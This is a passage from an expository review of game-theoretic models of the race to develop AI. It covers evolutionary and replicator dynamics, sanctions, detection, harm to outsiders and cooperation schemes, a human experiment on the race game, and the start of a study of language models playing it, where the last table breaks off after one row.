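The model still predicts safety there because it includes chance. Occasionally a developer tries playing safe, and very rarely enough others happen to copy the strategy that it begins to do better than playing unsafe. The reverse shift is even rarer, so in the long run the population is nearly always safe.

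That time can be extremely long. At a risk of 0.8 and β = 0.1, the stationary distribution is almost 100 percent safe, but a lone safe developer has only about a one-in-10^15 chance of taking over an unsafe population. If one developer tried playing safe every day, the first success would take about three trillion years on average. At β = 0.01 the chance is about one in a thousand, which is far more plausible. Antal, Nowak and Traulsen warn more generally that when selection is strong and mutation rare, a population can stay in one equilibrium for so long that its behaviour is a poor guide to the long-run average.

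**Replicator dynamics** remove chance altogether. They describe a very large population in which a strategy grows in proportion to its payoff advantage. If x is the share of safe developers, then

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(f_AS − f_AU),

where f_AS and f_AU are the average payoffs of the two strategies. An all-unsafe population stays as it is forever. If 5 percent of developers start out safe and the risk is 0.9, that 5 percent dies out, because safety pays only when at least 17 percent are safe. If half start out safe, safety spreads to everyone.

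*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* similarly analyses a shorter race, which people also played in an experiment. When AS and AU are the only strategies available, all-AS and all-AU populations are both stable at any risk from 0.515 to 0.921, compared with about 0.67 to 0.99 in the standard race.

This weakens the advice that regulators have nothing to correct in the compliance zone. At a risk of 0.8, developers earn 15.4 each in an unsafe population and 51 each in a safe one, but an unsafe population won't become safe if developers copy their most successful rivals. A temporary incentive that made about 42 percent of them safe would be enough to bring about the change. The zones describe where a population ends up after an unlimited time, but a regulator of an existing industry also needs to know how many developers are safe now.

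### When developers experiment more often

The switches between all-safe and all-unsafe are so rare partly because the model assumes that developers hardly ever try anything new. Antal, Nowak and Traulsen's condition requires the probability of mutation to be far below 1/Z², or one in 10,000 for a population of 100. Bova and colleagues make the same assumption in their model of private regulators, to keep the analysis simple. But people do experiment, and Antal, Nowak and Traulsen expect fairly high mutation rates in cultural learning. The model fitted to the players in the race experiment did best with a mutation rate of 5 percent and β = 0.01.

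A population that would otherwise stay unsafe can leave that state if its members try other strategies at random often enough (a high mutation rate). *Evolutionary dynamics, intrinsic noise and cycles of co-operation* (2010) shows this in a repeated cooperation game, where the stable state dominated by defectors disappears once the mutation rate exceeds about 0.5 percent. In new calculations for the AI race with a risk of 0.9, the mostly unsafe state similarly disappears above a mutation rate of about 0.3 percent if β = 0.01, and about 3 percent if β = 0.1.

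The table compares the versions, with only AS and AU in the population and β = 0.01 in the last two columns. The rare-mutation column gives the share of time a population of 100 is safe. The last column gives the share of safe developers in a very large population where a developer that reconsiders its strategy picks one at random 5 percent of the time.

| Disaster risk | Share that must be safe before safety pays | Replicator dynamics, starting 5% safe | Rare mutation | 5% mutation |
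|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | never pays | all unsafe | under 0.1% | 16% |
| 0.75 | 59% | all unsafe | 4% | 33% |
| 0.8 | 42% | all unsafe | 92% | 70% |
| 0.9 | 17% | all unsafe | over 99.9% | 85% |

With 5 percent mutation, the starting point no longer matters, and the mix of safe and unsafe developers changes gradually with risk instead of abruptly. Safe developers persist at a risk of 0.6, and some unsafe ones persist at 0.9. This is less alarming for a regulator than the standard model, because a small error in estimating the risk no longer reverses the prediction.

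The mutation rate does not affect which of the two strategies is more common. Safety is the less common behaviour at 0.75 and the more common one at 0.8 under both mutation rates, as Antal, Nowak and Traulsen's proof implies. This is not guaranteed with three or more strategies. In *Mutation-selection equilibrium in games with multiple strategies*, Antal, Traulsen and colleagues (2008) find one condition for a strategy to do well when mutation is rare and a different one when it is common.

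The mutation rate makes a large difference to the results for peer sanctions. With a risk of 0.7, a sanction that lowers the speed of both punisher and target by 1, and β = 0.01, a population of safe developers, punishers and unsafe developers is unsafe 95.5 percent of the time when mutation is rare. If mutation kept the three strategies equally common, safe developers would average a payoff of 34.2, punishers 33.7 and unsafe developers 28.4, so copying would favour the safe strategies. With 5 percent mutation, the population settles at about 17 percent unsafe, compared with 77 percent when no developer can punish.

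There are two reasons for this. Experimenting keeps some punishers in the population, so random drift can't remove them all and let unsafe developers return. It also raises the share of safe developers directly, because two of the three strategies are safe and a developer choosing at random will pick one of them two times out of three. Adding a second unsafe strategy would lower that share. Even so, Han and colleagues' assumption about mutation understates how well peer sanctions would work among developers who often try new strategies.

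### What if being caught cost the prize?

In the full version of the game, an unsafe developer loses only that round's sales, worth at most 2.4, if outsiders catch it. Han and colleagues report that their findings on sanctions and rewards still hold when they add this detection, but such a small penalty could hardly change a race for a prize of 10,000.

In its supplement, *To regulate or not* extends the penalty so that an offender also loses its market income in later rounds. This changes nothing in a short race, because the offender still wins. In a long race, where only the market matters, any chance of detection has the same effect as certain detection, provided the penalty lasts for a sizeable part of the race. This is because outsiders eventually catch the unsafe developer, which then earns almost nothing.

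They don't consider a penalty that takes away the prize. Suppose outsiders catch an always-unsafe developer at some point in the race with probability q, and it then forfeits everything, as it would in a disaster. If nobody else receives the forfeited prize, safety prevails when

(1 − p_r)(1 − q) < 1/(3s).

At a risk of 0.6, q has to be about 44 percent. A detection chance of only about 0.9 percent per round is enough to reach that over the 67 rounds of an unsafe race. If the prize went to the safe rival instead, q would have to be only about 24 percent.

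The formula also shows how much detection is too much. When q is two thirds, safety prevails once the risk exceeds 1 − 1/s, the level above which safety benefits developers as a group, whatever the speed advantage. When q is higher, detection suppresses unsafe work in part of the innovation zone, and with s = 1.5, safety prevails even at zero risk once q exceeds 78 percent. In the short race, these two values of q correspond to detection chances of about 1.6 and 2.2 percent per round. A regulator who could disqualify offenders would therefore need very little monitoring, but would have to set it quite precisely to avoid over-regulation in the models' sense.

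### Averages, fixed sanctions and all-or-nothing choices

Averaging payoffs per round rewards a developer for finishing early. The experimental race avoids this because both players stop after the same random number of rounds, nine on average, and keep their total earnings. With a prize of 100, two safe players expect 59 each and two unsafe players expect 68(1 − p_r) each, where p_r is the risk, so mutual safety is better when the risk is above about 0.13. With these payoffs, safe play prevails over unsafe play above about 0.66, so the dilemma zone runs from 0.13 to 0.66, compared with 0.34 to 0.775 in the standard race.

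Most companies probably fall somewhere in between, because they prefer money now to money later. If a developer discounted the future by 1 percent per round, finishing in 67 rounds instead of 100 would make the prize worth about 1.4 times as much. Leaving out market income, the dilemma zone would then run from 0.28 to 0.76. This choice hardly affects the risk at which safety spreads, but it greatly affects the risk at which safety becomes worth having, and therefore the warning about over-regulation.

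The sanction has a fixed size, so a developer that offends fifty times loses the same speed as one that offends once. Han and colleagues choose this as a minimal assumption, but it may greatly understate how effective small sanctions could be. With a fixed sanction, the punisher and the unsafe developer must each lose 1.5 in speed to stop the unsafe developer from winning. If each unsafe round instead took a further 0.012 off both speeds, the unsafe developer would stop after about 125 rounds, some five steps short of the finish. The race would then never end, and punishers would prevail over AU above a risk of 0.35, as they do with the largest fixed sanction. Cumulative sanctions could therefore work with much smaller individual penalties, though the punisher would still sacrifice its own project.

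The model assumes that AS plays SAFE in every round and AU plays UNSAFE in every round. This assumption favours safety, because the risk of disaster grows with the share of unsafe rounds, while even the smallest lead wins the whole prize. A developer that played UNSAFE only in the first round would finish half a round ahead of an always-safe rival. At p_r = 0.9, its chance of disaster would be about 0.9 percent, and it would earn about 101 per round, compared with 51 each for two safe developers.

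An all-safe population is not stable at any level of risk once developers can be slightly unsafe. The same is true of the race in the experimental study when it includes a strategy that opens with UNSAFE and then copies its rival. Always playing safe is not an equilibrium there at a risk of 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9. At 0.9 the only equilibrium is conditional safety, so safe behaviour can survive if developers are ready to retaliate.

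Without retaliation, the results change if developers can also alternate between SAFE and UNSAFE rounds, which gives them a speed of 1.25 and half the disaster risk of AU. At p_r = 0.9, an alternating developer earns about 70 against a safe rival, and the strategy prevails over both AS and AU. Each developer then has a 45 percent chance of disaster, and the average payoff is about 35, instead of 51 when everyone plays safe. The standard model, which omits this strategy, predicts almost perfect safety at this risk.

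This problem would be smaller if one lapse carried most of the danger. If a single unsafe round brought the full disaster risk, that round would benefit a team only when the risk was below about 0.5. The problem would also be smaller if a slight lead only slightly improved a team's chance of winning. In the 2013 model by Armstrong and colleagues, teams can choose any level of safety, but a small cut in precautions doesn't guarantee victory because teams differ in capability.

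### Which way each assumption pushes the results

Unless the table says otherwise, the values are for a short race with s = 1.5.

| Assumption | Effect of changing it | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Two developers in each race | More developers make safety harder to sustain: it prevails above 0.94 with five, instead of 0.78 | Han and colleagues |
| Selection intensity of 0.01 to 1 | Lower values blur the thresholds; with three strategies, β can also change which behaviour dominates | Antal and colleagues for two strategies; new calculations for three |
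| Unlimited time for rare switches | Over shorter periods, an unsafe population stays unsafe at risks up to 0.99 | New calculation; *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* for a similar race |
| Very rare mutation | More experimenting turns the jump into a slope and makes peer sanctions more effective | New calculations; Antal and colleagues for the general point |
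| Detection costs one round's sales | Longer loss of sales changes only long races; loss of the prize makes safety spread at much lower risks | Han and colleagues for sales; new calculation for the prize |
| Payoffs averaged per round | Using totals moves the dilemma zone down, to between 0.13 and 0.66 in the experimental race | *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* for 0.13; new calculation for 0.66 |
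| Sanctions of a fixed size | Sanctions that build up can stop an unsafe developer with small steps | New calculation |
| Always safe or always unsafe | Partly unsafe strategies undermine safety even at a risk of 0.9 | New calculation |

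## What changes if the harm falls on everyone or the race works differently?

In every race so far, a disaster wipes out the careless developer's winnings and harms nobody else. This assumption matters more than any single parameter. It may fit a product that fails, but people who worry about AI races usually have in mind a disaster that also hurts rivals and the public.

Han and colleagues assume that a disaster harms only the unsafe developer because they think the creator of a dangerous system faces the greatest threat. They also test one alternative, in which the disaster makes a safe rival lose a fraction γ of its payoff, from nothing at γ = 0 to everything at γ = 1. In a short race this changes neither threshold, because a safe developer facing an unsafe one loses the prize and earns only 0.6 per round, so it has almost nothing left to lose.

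In a long race, safe developers do have market income to lose. With no detection and γ = 1, the risk above which always-safe developers (AS) prevail over always-unsafe ones (AU) rises from 0.64 to 0.74, so sharing the loss produces more unsafe work. Han and colleagues count this as an improvement because it reduces the excess caution they find in long races. They conclude that shared risk lessens the need for regulation.

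However, their formula assumes that one developer's disaster can hurt a safe rival but not an unsafe one. If unsafe developers could also hurt each other, each would keep its winnings only when both avoided disaster, which has probability (1 − p_r)². In new calculations with full sharing, this change moves the dilemma zone in a short race from disaster risks of 0.33 to 0.78 to risks of 0.18 to 0.71. In a long race without detection, safety becomes better for developers above a risk of 0.29 instead of 0.50. The finding that shared risk makes little difference therefore depends on the assumption that unsafe developers can't hurt each other.

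### When outsiders bear the loss

Harm to people outside the race changes the picture much more. The following illustration is a new calculation, not a result from the papers. Suppose each disaster costs outsiders h times the half-prize that an unsafe developer stands to win from an equally unsafe rival. Leaving out market income, two safe developers produce B/W per round between them. Two unsafe ones produce sB/W, but on average they lose a share p_r of it, and outsiders lose h times as much again. Safety is better for everyone together when

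1 > s[1 − p_r(1 + h)],

which rearranges to

p_r > (s − 1)/[s(1 + h)].

Developers don't feel the outsiders' losses, so these losses have no effect on which strategy developers copy. With s = 1.5:

| Outside harm (h) | Safety is better for everyone above | Developers choose safety above | Developers choose safety above, if they pay for the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.78 | 0.47 |
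| 9 | 0.03 | 0.78 | 0.11 |

The innovation zone, where unsafe work is the better outcome, shrinks from a third of the range of possible risks to a thirtieth. If the harm to outsiders from a disaster were a thousand times the half-prize, the zone would end at a risk of about 0.03 percent.

This greatly weakens the warning about over-regulation. At a risk of 0.2, the peer sanction that lowered developers' earnings, which hurts its target a lot and its user little, does good overall with h = 1. At a risk of 0.1, it would still do harm with h = 1, but not with h = 9. A voluntary pledge has the opposite problem, because developers refuse to sign it when the risk is below about 0.34. Refusing is in their own interest, but with h = 1 it is bad for everyone else when the risk is between 0.17 and about 0.34.

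Outsiders can also gain from having a technology early. If a success is worth g times the half-prize to them, the threshold becomes (s − 1)(1 + g)/[s(1 + g + h)]. With g and h both equal to 9, safety is better when the risk is above 0.18, up from 0.03 when g is 0. The warning about over-regulation therefore still applies to a technology whose failures would do about as much harm as its successes would do good. For a technology that could kill a large part of the population, the warning applies only if the risk is tiny.

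Making developers pay for the harm, as in the last column of the table, would bring their choices closer to what is best for everyone. But a dilemma would remain, because an unsafe developer would still take the whole prize from a safe one. And a developer that has lost everything can't pay, so a regulator would have to collect the money beforehand, for example through compulsory insurance.

### Agreements among many small groups

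*The Tragedy of the AI Commons* (LaCroix and Mohseni, 2020) uses an evolutionary model without a race to study why developers would follow ethics guidelines that nobody enforces. A population of 100 is divided into groups, and each member either gives up some payoff to follow the guideline or ignores it. Unless enough members of a group follow it, there is some probability that every member loses part of what it has, including those who followed the guideline. As in the AI race game, players copy others who earn more, using the Fermi rule.

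A member gains from following the guideline only if its own contribution takes the group over the threshold. Following it therefore pays when

(chance of being the decisive member) × (expected loss if the group fails) > (cost of following).

Suppose half the members must follow the guideline for the group to succeed, and each member loses half of what it has, on average, if the group fails. In a new calculation, a member of a group of four has at most a 44 percent chance that its choice determines whether the group succeeds, so following the guideline can be worthwhile only if it costs less than 22 percent of what the member has. In a group of 20, that chance is at most 18 percent, and the cost has to be below 9 percent.

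LaCroix and Mohseni find the same pattern in general. Cooperation is most successful in small groups, when it requires little sacrifice and members think failure would be likely and serious. They recommend agreements within laboratories or professional bodies instead of one universal code, and advise against making many demands in a single proposal. For a global body such as UNESCO, they suggest a common framework that lets each country fill in the details.

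The advice about small groups depends on whom a disaster hurts. In the model, a group that fails loses only its own members' wealth, so a careful laboratory can protect itself. If one careless laboratory could cause a disaster for everyone, the whole population would in effect be a single large group, where cooperation does worst.

They also argue that overstating the danger may do less harm than understating it, because people who wrongly fail to cooperate lose more than people who cooperate needlessly. This holds when the loss from a disaster is far larger than the cost of preventing it. But in their own game, following the guideline is a waste if it costs more than the expected loss, so exaggerating the risk can also do harm.

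### Is the race a prisoner's dilemma?

The dilemma zone of the AI race game contains both a prisoner's dilemma, where restraint needs enforcement, and a coordination game, where each side mainly needs reassurance about the other. People disagree about which better describes the actual race.

The RAND model in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) has two countries, each of which can develop artificial general intelligence at a baseline pace or accelerate. The first to develop it receives A and the other receives B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, both countries' payoffs fall by c because of the added danger.

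Against a country that holds back, accelerating raises a country's expected share of the benefits by (0.5 − x)(A − B) and adds the cost c. The race is therefore a prisoner's dilemma when

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c,

and a coordination game when c is larger. With A = 100, B = 20 and x = 0.2, the dividing line is a cost of 24. Against a country that accelerates, however, accelerating is always the better reply, because both countries already face the danger.

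The opposing argument is that AI is so dangerous that the race cannot be a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose a country that builds a superintelligent system alone gains V if it can control the system, and loses D, along with everyone else, if it can't. If p is the probability of losing control, building alone is worse than a mutual pause when pD > (1 − p)V, or

p > V/(V + D).

If losing control is nine times as bad as winning is good, a risk of losing control above 10 percent turns the race into a coordination game. If it is 99 times as bad, a risk above 1 percent is enough. This threshold doesn't depend on how bad it would be to lose the race, although people who say a pause is impossible usually cite the fear of losing.

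The RAND model also becomes a coordination game when the danger is large enough, so the two arguments give the race the same structure and differ on whether the danger is that large. How each side behaves depends on what the leaders on both sides believe. Leaders who expect a controllable system and a great advantage face a prisoner's dilemma, even if an outside observer thinks they are wrong.

A coordination game also doesn't guarantee restraint. In the RAND example, a country that thinks its rival is equally likely to accelerate or hold back still does better by accelerating until the cost reaches 48, twice the dividing line. In the other model, if D is nine times V and losing the race is as bad as winning is good, building remains the better choice against such a rival until the risk reaches 18 percent, or 14 percent if losing carries no penalty. (These are new calculations.) Fear of losing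 therefore makes a pause harder to reach, though it can't turn a coordination game back into a prisoner's dilemma.

Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose repeatedly until one of them succeeds. Restraint then depends partly on what countries earn at each pace before the technology arrives. Suppose accelerating against a cautious rival would raise a country's payoff by 14 if the technology arrived this round. If the chance of arrival is 5 percent per round, restraint is stable as long as a country earns at least 0.74 more per round at the cautious pace while the race continues. If the chance is 50 percent, it has to earn at least 14 more. Restraint is therefore harder to sustain when the technology is likely to arrive soon, much as it is in the AI race game.

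### What firms do when they can see each other stop

Developers in the evolutionary models copy more successful developers and never look ahead. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) instead models two firms that anticipate each other's decisions, and a disaster ends the profits of both. Only developing the technology further risks a disaster. Each firm keeps developing until it decides to stop for good, after which it can still sell what it has built.

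Suppose another month of development raises a firm's own profit by 3 percent and lowers its rival's by 2 percent. If both firms continue for another month, each gains only about 1 percent, so together they would want to stop once the risk of disaster passed 1 percent per month. But each gains by continuing alone until the risk reaches 3 percent. Fudenberg and Koh's conditions, applied to these numbers, imply that the firms stop at exactly 3 percent. Between 1 and 3 percent they are in a prisoner's dilemma, and a charge that took away 2 points of the monthly gain would lower the stopping point to the 1 percent they jointly prefer.

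Above 3 percent, each firm wants to stop if its rival also stops. Both firms stop without any sanction if each sees immediately when the other stops and knows that the other is rational. A firm that stops knows that its rival will notice and will also stop, because it has no one left to race.

If a firm takes too long to learn that its rival has stopped, it can be rational for both to race forever, which makes disaster certain. Every equilibrium also ends in disaster when each firm thinks the other is likely to be a type that never stops. Better monitoring usually helps, but if news travels only a little faster, a firm may prefer to wait for proof that its rival has stopped before it stops itself. This can eliminate an equilibrium in which both would have stopped immediately.

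In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the same economists, firms can slow down, pause and restart while safety research advances at a steady rate. A firm that falls behind races to catch up, and one that gets ahead of the safety threshold may pause until safety research or its rival catches up. When the danger is low, permanent racing is an equilibrium but lasting joint restraint isn't. The reverse holds when the danger is high, and both are possible at levels in between.

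Conditional restraint fails in a short AI race game but succeeds here because this race has no finish line. Profits continue, so a firm that breaks away gains only until the other firm catches up. If firms can hide new capabilities for a while before releasing them, a firm that cheats can build a longer lead, which makes restraint harder to sustain.

If firms took some of society's losses into account, restraint would be an equilibrium in more cases. Faster safety research has the same effect, but if the danger rises in proportion to the firms' lead over safety research, racing can remain an equilibrium even when that research advances almost as fast as the firms do.

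### How much of the speed comes from the prize?

Gan tries to separate two reasons for racing. The first is that a lab bears only part of the danger its speed creates, and the second is that it wins a larger prize if it arrives early. In the model, three labs choose what share of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable, and a disaster at any of them ruins all three. A one-year lead multiplies a lab's odds of beating a rival by 2.5 but doesn't guarantee a win.

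Gan then removes each reason in turn. The length of the takeoff in the second row is a new calculation from the model's formula:

| What drives the labs | Computing power spent on capability | Length of the takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both reasons | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| The prize only | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Ignoring danger to rivals only | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
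| Neither, under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Removing the prize for speed closes 91 percent of the gap between the race and the common rule. But if the labs already take the danger to their rivals into account, removing the prize closes only the remaining 39 percent. The prize and the disregard for rivals multiply each other's effects, so the share due to each depends on which is removed first. Averaged over the two orders, the prize accounts for 65 percent of the gap. When Gan sets the chance of catastrophe in a full-speed race at 25 percent instead of 75, that average falls to 44 percent, and ignoring the danger to rivals becomes the larger cause.

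These illustrative figures depend on the strength of the competition. Gan set it so that racing labs would spend half their computing power on capability. If the advantage of arriving early is half as strong, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 49 percent. The winner-takes-all AI race game depends even more heavily on this advantage.

More competitors generally make the problem worse. In Gan's main version, the chance of catastrophe is 53 percent with two labs, 75 percent with three and 81 percent with four. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn reach a similar conclusion. According to Gan's summary, their model has a fixed pool of industry resources, and dividing the industry among more firms shifts those resources towards speed. In the AI race game, the dilemma zone also grows with the number of developers.

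One careful lab can't reduce the risk much alone. If it adopts the pace of the common rule, its two rivals only cut the share of their computing power used for capability research from 50 to 35 percent. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57 percent, and this drop is about a quarter of what the rule would achieve if it applied to all three labs.

Gan concludes that the White House accord of September 2026 wouldn't slow the race, because it provides for audits and controls but leaves each lab as much to gain from speed as before. The audits could still reduce the danger by making labs do more or better safety work, but labs would respond by speeding up. In the cases where Gan makes safety research more productive, the faster race cancels 26 to 34 percent of the benefit. Turning the accord into law would make the audits compulsory without changing this response. The model doesn't measure how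 well the audits work, so it can't show how much they would reduce the danger in practice.

Gan's common rule maximises the labs' own payoffs. It leaves out consumers, who may want better AI sooner, and people outside the labs whom a catastrophe would harm. If the harm to outsiders is much larger than the benefit of speed, even the 69-month takeoff is too fast.

### Which conclusions about sanctions and rewards carry over?

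In these models, a sanction works by removing what a developer gains from getting ahead. In the RAND example with a shared cost of 10, a country gains 14 by accelerating against a cautious rival and 24 against one that is also accelerating. A charge above 14 makes mutual restraint stable, and a charge above 24 makes restraint the better choice whatever the rival does. In Gan's model, a new calculation puts the charge at about 2.7 percent of a lab's expected winnings for each month by which it beats the date under the common rule. Although the harm to outsiders determines whether a sanction is worthwhile, how large it must be depends mostly on the prize.

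Both examples depend on somebody being able to see who is accelerating. So does the basic AI race game with sanctions, where this assumption goes unexamined. Abraham and colleagues conclude that countries need ways to verify each other's conduct, and the two papers by Fudenberg and Koh show how delay and secrecy can undo restraint that would otherwise hold without sanctions. The need for monitoring is therefore better supported than any particular penalty.

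Rewards need a source of funding. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) proposes a self-funding scheme. A matchmaker helps labs share computing power, data and research, charges them a fee for each deal, and spends the money on safety research. Labs join voluntarily because finding a partner and drawing up a contract themselves would cost more than the fee. A lab that later bypasses the matchmaker loses access to future deals.

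Sharing resources also brings dangerous AI closer, so the fee (a Pigouvian charge, in economists' terms) has to equal the expected damage each deal adds. The aim is to eliminate what Kapelko calls the Suicide Region, the conditions under which competition makes labs deploy a system even though they expect to lose by it. Kapelko proves that the fund closes this region in a finite time if the safety research it pays for adds little to AI's capabilities. A larger fund doesn't help if that research adds too much to them.

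The scheme is less effective in the most dangerous races. Suppose entering the market costs 10, a disaster costs each lab 100, and the lab that comes second gets a quarter of the value. Under Kapelko's condition, the Suicide Region closes once the chance of a safe deployment reaches 95 percent. If the runner-up gets only 5 percent of the value, that chance has to exceed 99.4 percent. If the winner takes everything, the region never closes completely while any risk remains.

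The fee may also deter the labs from joining. Kapelko expects them to join comfortably at moderate fees, but a fee that covers the full damage grows with the size of the disaster. Suppose safety research reduces the remaining risk at a rate of 10 percent a year, the labs have five years before deployment, and the value of their projects grows by 10 percent a year. The two labs would then join only if their projects were together worth more than about 1.2 times the damage. If the damage were larger than that, they would make no deal, which would avoid the extra danger but leave the fund empty.

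None of these models tests Han and colleagues' claim that sanctions are suitable when the risk is known to be high and rewards are suitable when it is unknown. LaCroix and Mohseni include neither incentive, though they cite evidence that rewards work better in similar dilemmas. Harm to outsiders weakens the case for rewards under uncertainty, because low risk is no longer enough to make unsafe work worth protecting if a disaster can do outsiders harm worth many times the prize.

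## Do people and language models behave as the models predict?

The AI race game dates from 2019, but the first results from people playing it appeared in July 2026, in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website for finding research participants, and paired them online. Each player ran a company that raced against their partner's. 340 people finished, and the main analysis covers 338 of them.

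### The race that people played

In each round, both players chose SAFE or UNSAFE at the same time. The speeds (1 and 1.5) and the payoffs for each round were the same as in the basic game. After every round, players saw both moves, both companies' progress and the risk each had built up. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20 percent chance of ending after the fifth and each later round, so the average length was nine rounds.

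Whoever was ahead at the end won a prize of 100, worth £2, and players who tied split it. A winner could then lose all its earnings from the race, but losers faced no such risk, even if they had played UNSAFE. The chance of this setback was the maximum risk, set at 10, 60 or 90 percent, multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner had played UNSAFE. For example, with a maximum of 60 percent, a winner who had played UNSAFE in a third of the rounds faced a 20 percent risk.

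The prize came to only about 11 per round, compared with 100 in the short race that most of the theory uses, so the earnings from each round mattered more. A player who started safe and then copied an always-unsafe rival would lose the prize but still earn 16.6 over nine rounds, more than a quarter of the 59 that each of two safe players would expect. In the standard short race, the same strategy earns about 4 percent of what a safe pair earns. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about races in which the prize is much larger than all other earnings.

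### Two predictions that failed

Fernández Domingos and Han publicly registered their hypotheses before collecting data, so that they couldn't later pick hypotheses to fit the results. They expected people to play UNSAFE less often when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent. They also expected a person's general attitude to risk to predict unsafe play. They measured that attitude before the race by having each player choose one of six gambles, ranging from a certain 28 to a coin toss between 2 and 70.

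The data supported neither hypothesis. The table compares people's choices from the second round on with the predictions of the evolutionary model that the researchers built for this race, using strong selection:

| Maximum risk | Predicted unsafe play | People's unsafe play |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99.2% | 64% |
| 60% | 98.0% | 56% |
| 90% | 1.9% | 56% |

People played more safely than the model predicted at the two lower risks and far less safely at the highest. The model predicts that unsafe play will fall sharply somewhere between a risk of 60 percent and one of 90 percent, but people's behaviour did not change between those levels.

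The researchers added the 10 percent condition after seeing that people were not behaving as the original model predicted. In a simple comparison, this condition had significantly more unsafe play than the 60 and 90 percent conditions. But that comparison treats the two members of a pair as independent, although they were reacting to each other. The three conditions no longer differ significantly when the analysis accounts for pairing and players' backgrounds.

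The researchers also ran the conditions one after another instead of assigning people to them at random. South Africans made up 69 percent of the players in the 10 percent condition and 23 percent in the 60 percent condition, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

The experiment does not test how strategies spread. Each person played one race and never saw how players in other pairs were doing, so nobody could copy the more successful ones. The evolutionary prediction describes a population after much copying, but these players were new to the game. A closer test would have people play many races and show them what the top earners did.

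### What players responded to

The data supported neither hypothesis, so Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns. They used a logistic regression, which estimates how each factor changes the odds of playing UNSAFE, on 2,888 decisions. Any patterns found this way are exploratory, and a new experiment would have to confirm them.

The clearest pattern was that players were more likely to play UNSAFE when their rival had just done so. In the fullest version of the analysis, the odds were then about 1.8 times as high (coefficient 0.607, p = 0.002), enough to raise an even chance of playing UNSAFE to about 65 percent. Players who opened with UNSAFE also played it somewhat more often later, but this effect was only marginally significant in the fullest version (coefficient 0.217).

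The finding in the paper's title is less secure. The coefficient for being one step ahead is −0.296 (p = 0.048), so a player one step behind would play UNSAFE about 57 percent of the time instead of 50. But this figure applies only when both players chose SAFE in the previous round. Adding up the paper's coefficients gives the effect in the other situations:

| Previous round | Effect of being one step further ahead on the log-odds of UNSAFE |
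|---|---|
| Both SAFE | −0.30 |
| Player SAFE, rival UNSAFE | −0.08 |
| Player UNSAFE, rival SAFE | +0.17 |
| Both UNSAFE | +0.21 |

Among players who had just played UNSAFE, those who were ahead were, if anything, more likely to play it again. A simpler analysis, which estimates one effect for all situations, also shows slightly more unsafe play among those ahead. This may be because players who prefer UNSAFE get ahead by playing it, which could hide a real effect of falling behind. An experimenter could separate players' preferences from the effect of their position by giving randomly chosen players a head start.

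The preregistered analysis, which allows some pairs to be less safe than others throughout the race, also weakens the result about rivals. The coefficient for the rival's last move falls to 0.282 and narrowly misses significance (p = 0.057). Part of the apparent copying may therefore come from pairs in which both players were inclined to take risks anyway.

Fernández Domingos and Han warn that none of these coefficients shows cause and effect, because each choice depends on everything that has happened in the race so far. These factors also predict little. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Phu-Hoa Pham, Fernández Domingos, Han and colleagues trained a classifier to predict people's next move from both players' last moves, their positions, the risk and the round. Its balanced accuracy, which weights SAFE and UNSAFE moves equally, was 54 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

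### A strategy that opens with UNSAFE

Many players opened with UNSAFE and then reacted to their rival. To represent them, Fernández Domingos and Han added "conditionally antisocial safe" (CAS) to the usual three strategies, which are always safe (AS), always unsafe (AU) and conditionally safe (CS). CAS plays UNSAFE in the first round and then copies the rival's previous move.

Against an always-safe (AS) rival, CAS plays UNSAFE once, gains half a step and then plays SAFE for the rest of the race. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90 percent, its chance of a setback is only 10 percent. Its expected payoff is about 99, compared with 59 for each player when two AS players race each other. CAS can therefore displace AS at all three risk levels.

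With strong selection, the model predicts that AU dominates when the maximum risk is below about 20 percent, CAS between about 20 and 60 percent, and CS above that. The change from AU to CAS hardly affects behaviour, because two CAS players open with UNSAFE and then copy each other's UNSAFE moves until the race ends. Predicted unsafe play falls only when CS takes over, because two CS players never play UNSAFE against each other.

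CS does well at high risk partly because it loses to unsafe rivals. A CS player stays half a step behind an AU player, never wins, and so never faces a setback. At a maximum risk of 90 percent, the CS player keeps its payoff of 16.6, while an AU player facing the same rival would expect only 6.8. If losers ran the same risk as winners, a CS player would expect about 3.3 and would no longer do better than an AU player against an unsafe rival. The prediction that CS spreads through an unsafe population therefore depends on the rule that only winners can suffer a setback. In reality, a company that cut corners could cause a disaster without being in the lead.

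The strong-selection model fits people's choices badly. With the mutation rate set at 5 percent, a selection intensity of β = 0.01 gave the best fit. At that intensity, a player copies someone who earned 50 more only 62 percent of the time. This version reproduces the small differences between the three conditions, but that is weak evidence for the model. According to a new calculation for a nine-round race, random choice among the four strategies would produce UNSAFE about half the time at any level of risk. People played it 56 to 64 percent of the time, so it is hard to tell from the data whether they copied others very noisily or didn't copy them.

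### Language models in the same race

In August 2026, Pham and colleagues had language models play the same race against copies of themselves. In each round, a model received a prompt with the maximum risk, the state of the race and the previous moves, then chose SAFE or UNSAFE. A separate program calculated the payoffs. The seven models were Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, OpenAI's GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano, and three of Google's Gemini models (3 Flash, 3.1 Flash-Lite and 3.5 Flash-Lite). The paper's title calls them frontier models, although the nano and Flash-Lite models are small, cheap versions.

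Each model played ten races at each risk level. For five of them, the paper gives the share of unsafe play at each level:

| Model | 10% risk | 60% risk | 90% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
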